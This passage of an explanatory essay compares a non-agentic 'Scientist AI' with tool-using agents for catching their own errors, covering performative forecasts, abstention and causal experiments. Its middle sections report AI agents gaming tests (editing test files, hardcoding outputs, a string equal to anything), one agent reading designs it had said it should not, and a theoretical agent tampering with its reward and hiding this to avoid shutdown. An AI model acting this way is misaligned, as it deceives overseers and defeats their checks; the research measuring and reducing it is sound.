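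The system can also check its own probabilities against each other. Suppose the Predictor gives an 80% chance that a function returning 1 March is correct. The Explainer then brings up the contract, and the Predictor gives a 90% chance that it specifies 28 February. If the function cannot be correct when the contract specifies 28 February, its chance of being correct is at most 10%, so at least one of the estimates is wrong. The system can detect this error by reasoning alone, though the contradiction doesn't show which estimate is wrong. The 2026 paper's objective penalises such contradictions during training, and in use the system can average over several of the Explainer's proposals instead of relying on the quick answer. However, estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the contract.

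Where the evidence is thin, the probability should stay away from 0 and 1, which shows people which questions to investigate. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as a case where the Predictor is confident but the posterior, Pₙ, does not support that confidence. At one setting, the Predictor fails if it gives a claim a probability above 95% when Pₙ gives it less than 90%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof depends mostly on the assumption that the Predictor approaches Pₙ on the questions people actually ask. Misleading data may also cause Pₙ to give a false claim a high probability, and a Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly would make the same error.

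Uncertainty also doesn't cover a theory that the system has never considered. The 2025 paper compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. Reasoning and analogy help, but only visiting every spot could guarantee that no mountain is missing. The proposed remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have put forward. This protects against overlooking known ideas, but not against Deutsch's case, in which nobody has had the right idea yet. The system then relies on its freedom to speculate. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that proposes hypotheses can even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral estimator judges them. The design permits much of the exploration of thoughts that Byrnes considers necessary, but restricts what may reward that exploration.

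### Experiments for others to carry out

When existing records cannot decide between two theories, somebody has to collect new ones. Bengio and colleagues propose in 2025 that the system design experiments and that people perform or simulate them. A good experiment is one that should reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. For an experiment e with possible outcomes o,

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\,[\,H(\theta \mid o, e)\,]$$

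where H measures uncertainty in bits and the second term is the uncertainty expected to remain afterwards. Take the two theories of the bank's server when they are equally probable. They agree about an ordinary renewal in June, so watching one gains nothing. They disagree about a yearly subscription that starts on 29 February, so submitting one to the bank's test server gains one full bit.

The system simulates experiments instead of running every possible one. In each simulation, it samples a candidate experiment, then a theory from the posterior, then an outcome that would be likely if that theory were correct. A second network learns from many such simulations to estimate how informative an experiment would be, and its estimates are used to train a generator of new proposals. A guardrail screens out dangerous or unethical proposals.

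The method computes the gain from theories the system already has, so it can miss errors that those theories share. If both theories of the server make the same wrong prediction about June, the formula gives an ordinary renewal a gain of zero, even though watching the renewal would expose the error. Human scientists often find such errors by accident or because someone insists on checking what everyone believes. People could find them here too, but they would have to ignore the system's ranking.

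People would also have to initiate any experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world". They add that users have no way to give it such a drive. This is hard to reconcile with an experiment generator, unless the generator is a service that people use when they want it. Bengio supports this reading in his talk, where he compares the system to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments but whose understanding others can use to plan them.

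### What is slower and what is lost

Corrections to a single answer can be quick. The 2026 design places the Predictor inside a *Scaffold*, ordinary program code that can search, query databases or run other programs according to rules that people can audit. If a test of the date function fails, the Scaffold can include the failure in the context of a new question, and the probability that the function works should drop at once. But the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so a lasting correction requires another training run. Until then, a similar question will get the old answer unless the Scaffold supplies the failure again.

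The greater loss is that the Predictor cannot choose its evidence. An agent that acts on a false belief about leap days will eventually see a renewal fail, so its own mistakes lead it to the data it needs. The Predictor's data come only from what other people did and recorded. If it is confidently wrong about one bank and nobody tests that bank, the error remains. Its developers can collect more data where it is uncertain, but that won't direct them to the mistakes it is confident about.

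Practice inside a model of the world can replace some of this experience. The 2025 paper uses Go as an example. The rules fit on about a page of code, yet playing well takes a large network, which can learn from as many simulated games as its developers can run. The Scientist AI would generate its own practice questions from its theories in much the same way. But the rules of Go are known and correct. A system that practises on a mistaken theory of the bank will get better at predicting what the theory implies rather than how the bank behaves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in a learned model can grow when other training builds on them, and they rely on averaging over many theories to limit the damage.

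The restriction slows learning more when tests are quick and easy. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes very little effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Easy checks have let systems generate and score huge numbers of candidates and improve bounds on problems that had been open for decades. A learner that had to wait for its next training run to benefit from those scores would fall far behind. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by running many checks before they fix the dataset, since program outputs and proofs count as facts. In a drug study that takes months, any learner has to wait for the result, so retraining afterwards adds proportionally less delay.

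### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for predictions that change what they predict, as Google Maps' directions change the traffic. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody forecasts one, and every 10 percentage points in the forecast keep enough drivers away to lower that chance by 6 points. A forecast of 90% would lower the chance to 36%, so it would be badly wrong. A forecast of about 56% would be right, because it would lower the chance to about 56%.

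The 2026 paper expresses this as a condition on the released probability q:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here y is the event, x is the context, and Q̃ is the answer the Scaffold releases. The "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an action that sets the answer to q, not as a clue about the road. The Predictor should still give q as its answer after accounting for the effects of releasing q.

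Some questions have several consistent answers. A forecast of a 5% chance of a bank run may keep depositors calm, while a forecast of 90% may start the run. The Scaffold then chooses by explicit, audited criteria, such as the lower predicted risk of harm. If no answer is consistent, it can release the one that comes closest. The 2025 paper also suggests asking what would happen if someone deleted the answer before anyone read it. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

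Self-fulfilling forecasts are especially hard to correct because the outcomes match them, leaving no error to detect. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give a simple example. A number starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the Predictor's forecast of that chance, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. These forecasts would push the number to 10 and keep it near there, and they would be perfectly accurate throughout, so adding the results to the next dataset would reveal nothing wrong.

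The symmetry rule excludes a Predictor that steers towards 10. Swapping up and down leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pushes up at 5 must push down equally hard at −5. Steering towards 10 would require pushing up at both. The rule still permits steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. The rule holds strictly for the training process and the ideal posterior, but an imperfect Predictor can break it by making lopsided errors.

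### When the system withholds an answer

*Abstention* is a separate step in which the Scaffold releases no probability at all, not even one near 50%. Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without that answer. If the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it does not) by a set threshold or more, the Scaffold returns "noprediction". In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds the 55% estimate.

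The check uses the same Predictor that produced the answer. It can catch a hazard that a direct query to the Predictor would reveal, but a hazard missing from the data will be missing from both estimates. The 2026 paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may not be true for a subscription service that has to renew accounts tonight.

### Mistakes outside the safety proof

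The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns Predictors that are dangerous even behind this guardrail. It limits the probability that training produces one:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The argument that R is tiny is that a dangerous Predictor would need to make many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot gradually, a Predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each user, always in the dangerous direction. If each of these errors occurred in one Predictor in 100, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

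Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A wrong renewal date is such a mistake, so the theorem offers no assurance that the system would find it. They also leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. This matters because missing data can produce errors that look coordinated. If no record shows how vulnerable users react to a certain kind of reassurance, the posterior may put the probability of harm too low in all 10,000 turns. That Predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, which measures danger by the posterior's own probabilities.

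*AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and operational controls. If an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor can forecast its effects, but something other than the Predictor should also check the patch.

### Tests and the extension to agents

The case for the Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to future work but describes tests that could count against it. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it. Researchers could also check whether the system distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" across paraphrases and translations. According to the 2025 paper, researchers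 had tried the methods for approximating a posterior over theories only in specific domains, with theories short enough for fairly small networks. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is now testing each component at increasing scales.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, said critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper and think it may arrive too late because other systems are improving so quickly. Wiblin asked why the leading companies were not investing in it if it could make AI more capable as well as safer. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. The first reason no longer applies, since the 2026 paper appeared in July.

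In the same interview, Bengio described turning the Predictor into an agent by having it estimate the probability that each possible action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then using those estimates to choose actions. He said that a modified form of training could give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The agent would have much of the access to feedback that the Predictor lacks. When repairing the date function, for example, it could run a test and use the result to choose its next step. Whether it could also learn permanently from the result depends on the modified training. The 2026 paper does not cover the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and warns that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure to influence the world.

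## The case that more actions can weaken self-correction

An agent's incentive to influence the world can include an incentive to alter the tests and rewards that reveal its errors. If it can alter them, it can hide an error without fixing it. Extra actions can also do harm without tampering. An agent that gathers its own evidence may gather only what supports its first guess, and an agent with many tools may pick the wrong one.

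### Changing the test instead of the code

Suppose the subscription agent's function returns 1 March and a test expects 28 February. The agent can make the test pass by fixing the function or by editing the test to expect 1 March. The second is *test tampering*, a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in a way the people who set the score did not intend.

Reward hacking is hard to count because a passing test usually looks the same whether the agent solved the task or cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem with tests that no correct program could pass. They modified 349 software repair tasks and 103 algorithm problems. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected result, for instance from 2 to 3. In another, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. The instructions told agents to follow the written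 specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%, so every pass could be counted as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the algorithm problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more varied ways. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string, so it passed a test that required the error code to equal two different strings.

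When Zhong and colleagues hid the repair tasks' tests from the agents, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. The fall in cheating is partly a result of how it was measured, since an agent can hardly pass an absurd test it has never seen. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the original tasks recovered. Read-only access reduced cheating especially well in Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognised a test and returned whatever the test expected. Reading the tests therefore helped agents correct their work, and they lost little when they could no longer edit them.

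Averaged over all the models, letting agents resubmit after a failed test raised their success on solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

Those models date from 2025, but newer agents cheat too. Of the nine agents tested in *CheatBench* (2026), Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9% overall, and Claude Opus 5.5 least, at 11.2%. Better error detection would not have helped in one case, where Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's designs immediately after stating that it should not read them.

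Developers can compare an agent's score on the tests it can see with its score on tests they withhold. *SpecBench* (2026), which covers longer programming projects, defines the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

where the first score is for the visible tests and the second for the withheld ones. An agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the withheld ones has a gap of 38 points. Some agents produced a gap by memorising the visible tests in a lookup table. Others built features that worked separately but not together, which may have been an honest failure. Withheld tests may also add little to a careful reading of the code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model acting as judge detected clear cases of reward hacking very well, and that withheld tests improved detection only minimally.

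### Tampering with the reward

In *reward tampering*, an agent changes the mechanism that delivers its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether people want it to gather rocks or diamonds. The agent discovers it can get more reward by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare training an AI with rewards to training a bear cub with fish. The cub does tricks to get fish, but the grown bear can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward comes from outside the agent's environment. For a general-purpose agent on a computer, however, the reward is a number in memory, and an agent with enough access can overwrite it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the policy with the highest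 long-term reward is to tamper with the number and keep people from undoing the change.

For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point for each task it completes and completes 80% of them. Over 1,000 tasks, honest work earns 800 points. Overwriting the reward number earns 1,000 if nobody notices, and nothing if people notice at once and shut the agent down. Tampering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of discovery is below 20%, so the agent would have a reason to wait and to hide its intentions. Once it had tampered, it would receive full reward for right and wrong renewal dates alike, so it could no longer use the reward to detect its errors.

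This argument concerns an ideal reward maximiser, and training may produce something else. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe a video-game agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, usually at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because it had learned to pursue a place rather than the reward. They expect a more capable agent to work out what produced its past rewards, and they cite weak forms of tampering in engineered scenarios. That is some evidence that models can tamper, but it doesn't settle whether training makes them pursue reward for its own sake.

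### Choosing the evidence

An agent can avoid learning that it is wrong without changing any tests, by choosing inputs that don't expose the error. For example, if its date function mishandles leap days, trying it on 30 June, 15 October and 31 December gives three correct answers and misses the error.

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers rising by two" may try 8-10-12 and hear "yes", although the rule is any three increasing numbers. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this game to eleven language model set-ups, with up to 45 tests each. All eleven proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. They found the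 rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those that sought more contradictions tended to succeed more often. A confirming test can expose a guess that is too broad, but the hidden rules here were mostly broader than the guesses.

Agents that search for documents can go wrong in a similar way. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes trials in which agents received a wrong hypothesis from the user before searching a balanced set of sources. The worst-affected model's accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. The effect was smaller and less consistent when the agents produced the hypothesis themselves, so some of the loss may have come from trusting the user. Some models neglected the opposing sources, while others opened them and still answered wrongly.

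The largest study of this problem, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on scientific tasks in eight domains. It ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for instance to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding reagents or to infer a hidden circuit from measurements between its terminals.

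In 68% of the annotated runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in only 26%, it revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the runs and was also one of the models under study, but its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time on a sample of 25 runs.

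The 68% figure sounds worse than it is, because a run counted if the agent ignored even one result. Ignored results were also most common, at 82%, in the domains with a known procedure, where the agents did best. A chemist following a reliable recipe can ignore many readings without harm. In the domains that needed hypotheses, the rate was 60%, but an ignored reading there could leave a wrong identification uncorrected.

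Each model worked in two *scaffolds*, the programs that pass a model's commands to its tools and return the results. One made the model write out its reasoning along with each command, and the other used structured commands. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. But both scaffolds gave access to the same tools, so the 1.5% doesn't measure the effect of restricting tools. The study shows that the freedom to experiment isn't enough for self-correction, but not that less freedom would have been better.

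The clearest case in which extra actions do harm is when an agent can repeat an analysis until it likes the result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that agents can quickly produce endless plausible analyses, from which someone can select the favourable ones. Suppose the subscription company asks whether a new renewal date reduces cancellations, when in fact it makes no difference. If each independent analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway, the chance that at least one of k analyses finds it is

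$$1 - 0.95^k$$

When there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 5% with one analysis and 64% with twenty independent analyses. An agent that reports only its best result will therefore be wrong more often as it is allowed to run more analyses. It can avoid misleading readers by reporting all twenty results, without being limited to fewer analyses.

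### The number of tools

*ComplexMCP* found that irrelevant tools can lower success but left open whether an operator should simply offer fewer. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested several ways of shortening the list, giving four models 102 tasks involving calendars, e-mail and files, with a library of 100 simulated tools.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
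|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 100 | 83% |
| The ten that best match the request by keyword | 10 | 72% |
| The five that best match the request by keyword | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 5.73 | 65% |
| Every tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1.90 | 99% |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1 | 99% |

A short list helped only when it contained the right tool. To move a dentist's appointment, for example, an agent must first search for the event. The successful filters included the search tool because they used a description of what each tool needs and produces to work out the steps in advance, in effect planning for the model. The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with the whole library and 94% with one tool at a time, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way.

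A filter that shows an AI system only the next step of a plan may also leave it without a way to notice that the plan has failed. For the date function, the shortest route might be to open the file and edit it without running a test. Babu and Iyer acknowledge this problem and suggest adding diagnostic tools when a step fails or the situation is uncertain. But a silent error triggers neither condition, so the filter might never offer the test.

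Other comparisons have mixed results. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time from short lists whose length varied with the request, and 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools. In *TRACER* (2026), three of four models did better with 5 well-chosen tools than with all 128, but on a banking benchmark GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with all the tools. *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis, reports that large models did better with all 100 tools than with only the ones they needed, while smaller models did better with fewer.

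Newer models may be harder to distract. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) added five irrelevant tools to those a mathematics problem required. GPT-5 scored 99.2% with and without them, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 57.9% to 55.3%. However, GPT-5 used a tool on only about one problem in twenty, so the extra tools had little chance to mislead it.

The information a tool provides may matter more than the number of tools. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) describes 25 tasks in which GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to diagnose software. Removing the tools for reading team discussions and feature plans did not significantly change their accuracy, but removing the tool for reading the software's logs noticeably lowered it. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with errors showing up in the logs.

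### Whether the fault lies in the freedom or the training

Those who favour freedom of action can reply that the problem comes from training and incentives. If an agent can always leave an action unused, as Gwern argues, then an agent that edits tests has learned a bad habit, and locking the test file won't teach it a better one. A system that can't run experiments does no better, because it has no unfavourable results to learn from, even though it can't pick out favourable ones.

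Ignoring evidence seems to have little to do with how freely an AI system can act. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a YouTuber who asked chatbots what would happen if he let go of one end of a horizontal pen. ChatGPT predicted that the free end would drop. He then held the pen level with one hand on live video, and ChatGPT replied that it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected". It made this error without having chosen the evidence or run an experiment.

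In a more systematic test, Ríos-García and colleagues started some agents with the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including its tool calls and results. One or two of these steps improved performance on tasks with a known procedure, but on the harder chemistry tasks, success improved only when the agents received nearly the whole solution. This suggests that these models had trouble using evidence as well as choosing it.

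*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares two authors with that study, attributes such faults partly to training data. Journals publish few failed experiments, so models see few examples of a scientist abandoning an idea. Newer models may already be improving. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, reports that models' ability to discover the laws of unfamiliar simulated worlds improved sharply over six months. The agency also tried more elaborate scaffolding on a separate task and found almost no automatic benefit.

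A better way to separate the two explanations is to hold the available actions constant and change something else. On algorithm problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing only the instructions, although o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest wording. Jhaveri and colleagues told models to consider opposites or track two complementary rules. Average success rose from 42% to 56% among the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, with no new kind of test. When the researchers trained models to do this without the prompt, the improvement carried over to a different discovery task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) also links reinforcement learning late in training to substantially more reward hacking.

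Changing the available actions can also change how much the same model cheats. Making tests read-only stopped one kind of cheating, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that simple protections in the environment cut hacking by 87.7% without reducing task success. But adding an action can reduce cheating too. When Zhong and colleagues let agents abandon an impossible task and ask for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory repair tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

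Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight recent models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Agents had an added action, an added instruction, both, or neither. The action was a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority, and the instruction was a written policy against editing tests or hardcoding answers. Each of the four conditions had 360 runs, and the table gives the share of runs with reward hacking.

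| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| **No written policy** | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| **Written policy** | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The policy made more difference than the tool, but every model hacked least when it had both. The agents solved about half of the problems with or without them, so the fall in hacking came with no detectable loss in performance. The agents hacked mainly when the test itself was wrong. On comparable problems with sound tests, hacking was close to zero even without the tool or the policy. There were only nine faulty problems, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work, but giving these agents a legitimate way to object did reduce their hacking.

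All 19 remaining cases under the combined condition came from two Gemini models, and 15 of them involved edits to the test files. Read-only files would have blocked those edits, but some may have been justified. Gomez counted any change to a test as hacking, even when the agent's program was correct. If a test checks for the wrong renewal date, the test needs correcting. An agent with read-only access can report the error, but it remains until someone with permission to edit the test fixes it.

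## What can be learned without acting

Suppose an operator lets the subscription agent read the billing service's logs but change nothing. In the logs, a fault flag, which is a setting in the program, tends to be on when the service is slow. The flag may put the service into a cautious mode that slows it down, or a monitor may turn the flag on whenever it detects that the service is already slow. An agent that believes the flag causes the slowness will recommend disabling it. If the slowness actually triggers the flag, disabling it will leave customers waiting as long as before and the engineers without a warning.

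### Seeing the flag and setting the flag

Write F = 1 when the flag is on and S = 1 when the service is slow. Over a long period, the hours in the log divide like this:

| | Slow (S = 1) | Normal (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag on (F = 1)** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Flag off (F = 0)** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The flag is on half the time, and 80% of those hours are slow. If F causes S, the flag is on with probability 0.5 and the speed matches it with probability 0.8, so each matching pair (on and slow, or off and fast) has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and each mismatch has probability 0.1. If S causes F, the service is slow with probability 0.5 and the flag matches the speed with probability 0.8, which gives the same four numbers. Any log of separate hours is therefore equally probable under both explanations, so logging more hours would not change the odds between them.

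The explanations differ about what happens when somebody intervenes and sets the flag, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(F = 1). As Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, explain, the forced variable no longer responds to its usual causes, while everything else works as before. Seeing the flag on makes slowness 80% probable under either explanation, but setting it does not:

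$$P(S=1 \mid \mathrm{do}(F=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if } F \text{ causes } S \\ 0.5 & \text{if } S \text{ causes } F \end{cases}$$

If slowness causes the flag, turning the flag on by hand does nothing to the service, which stays slow half the time.

A third possibility is *confounding*, in which a common cause makes two things vary together. Suppose the service is under heavy load in half of all hours. Load always turns the flag on and makes the service slow 80% of the time. In the other hours, the flag stays off and the service is slow 20% of the time. The log would again contain the same four numbers, although neither F nor S affects the other.

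| Explanation | Chance of S = 1 after seeing F = 1 | Chance of S = 1 after setting F = 1 | Chance of F = 1 after setting S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F causes S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| S causes F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Load causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Setting the flag can't show whether a slow service triggers the flag or load causes both. To find out, someone has to slow the service down on purpose and watch the flag.

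How the experimenter chooses the hours also matters. If an engineer turns the flag on only during busy hours, load will slow the service and the flag will appear responsible. The usual remedy is to choose the hours at random, for example by coin toss, so that load can't influence when the flag is on. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) traces this remedy to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s.

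### Sixteen trials, whoever runs them

Take the first two explanations and start with even odds. Each time someone sets the flag and the service turns out slow, the odds in favour of "F causes S" rise by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Each time the service runs normally, they fall by a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If F really does cause S, the average gain per trial, measured in natural logarithms (nats), is

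$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, of evidence, so about 16 trials should be enough. The odds actually reached depend partly on luck, since 13 slow results out of 16 give about 29 to 1, while 12 give only about 7 to 1.

This calculation doesn't depend on who set the flag. An agent that reads a colleague's report of the 16 trials should reach the same odds as the colleague, provided the report makes clear that somebody set the flag. If the trials are logged as ordinary hours with the flag on, the agent will give each slow hour a probability of 0.8 under both explanations and learn nothing from the trials.

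People, however, learn less from watching. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a simulated machine and four objects, some of which could switch it on. In some games any one of the active objects was enough, and in others the machine needed all of them together. One group chose its own tests, and each member of a second group watched the tests of someone in the first. When the machine needed all the active objects, 69% of those who chose their tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. An observer may have a different question from the one the test was chosen to answer.

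People in a third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's tests. Proposing tests without seeing their outcomes was evidently not enough. Only 12% of the group identified the right objects in the harder games, perhaps because they matched the outcomes to the wrong tests.

Six language models played the same game, but all of them chose their own tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether models also do worse when they only watch. In the harder games, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts. The older deepseek-chat, the weakest model, did so in only 1 of 24, so choosing its own tests helped it very little. Among the people who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 succeeded.

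### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner should never turn down free evidence. The idea was older: Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Let p be a possible result of an observation, a an available act, and EU the expected utility, or average payoff. Then

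$$\sum_{p} P(p)\, \max_{a} EU(a \mid p) \;\ge\; \max_{a} EU(a)$$

An agent that sees the result before acting can pick the best act for that result, instead of picking one act in advance. It can't do worse by looking, since it could always ignore the result and choose the act it would have chosen anyway.

Suppose disabling the flag gains 10 points if F causes S and loses 6 if S causes F, while leaving it alone scores 0. If the two are equally likely, disabling the flag gains 2 points on average. Now suppose the agent can first see, without losing points, the result of one trial in which someone set the flag. The probability that the service was slow in that trial is 0.8 if F causes S and 0.5 if S causes F. The agent should disable the flag if the service was slow and leave it alone otherwise. This gains 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.5 points on average, so a single trial adds half a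 point.

Gwern's argument that an agent can always decline to act has the same structure, but Good's theorem is about information, which a read-only agent can receive from someone else. The theorem also has two conditions, and setting a flag on the live billing system could break both. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that the observation must be "free", meaning that it uses no money or time and forgoes no opportunities, and that making it must not affect anything on which the success of the later act depends. Reading the result of a trial on a copy normally meets both conditions.

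The theorem also requires the agent to maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Ahmed and Salow argue that even then, looking can sometimes leave the agent worse off. They imagine a clock without markings whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A person who looks can tell the direction only to within one step, so if the hand points to 53, the possibilities are 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident in "even", pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is even, and loses. The same thing happens at every position, with odd and even swapped when the hand points to an even number, so the person would have done better not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that someone can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is. *Can free evidence be bad?* separately shows that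 the theorem does not extend to agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities.

For today's agents, the habit of ignoring results, described in the previous section, probably matters more.

Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares two sources of evidence. It calls one experiment more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a person using the first could achieve any expected losses achievable with the second. This is guaranteed if a person could imitate the second experiment's results by adding random noise to the first's, without knowing the truth. Blackwell proved that the two conditions are equivalent when there are only two hypotheses. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a more general proof that removed an earlier restriction to experiments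 with finitely many outcomes.

Setting the flag is more informative than watching it for determining whether F causes S or S causes F. A person could imitate the result of watching the flag with a coin weighted to land heads 80% of the time. But setting the flag doesn't show how often it comes on by itself, which an agent can read directly from the log. An agent that needs to know both the direction of causation and this frequency needs both sources.

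Blackwell's comparison also shows that inaccurate records are less informative. If a colleague reports one result in ten backwards, the chance of reading "slow" falls from 0.8 to 0.74 when F causes S and stays at 0.5 when S causes F. Each trial then provides about 0.12 nats, so the agent needs about 25 trials instead of 16. Acting for itself would help this agent, as would more accurate reports from the colleague.

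### How many experiments it takes

Real systems have many more than two variables. Eberhardt and colleagues calculated how many experiments are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to work out every causal relation among N variables. The number is N − 1 if each experiment can randomise only one variable, and about log₂(N) + 1 if each can randomise any number of variables at once, independently of one another. For 1,000 variables, that means 10 experiments instead of 999.

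Fewer experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. Randomising one variable of a pair and leaving the other alone shows whether the first affects the second, but randomising both reveals nothing about the link between them. The best plan therefore randomises half of the variables, then half of each resulting group, until every pair has been split between randomised and non-randomised variables at least once. When the number of variables, N, is a power of two, the last experiment can be passive observation, because passive data can still show which variables are directly linked.

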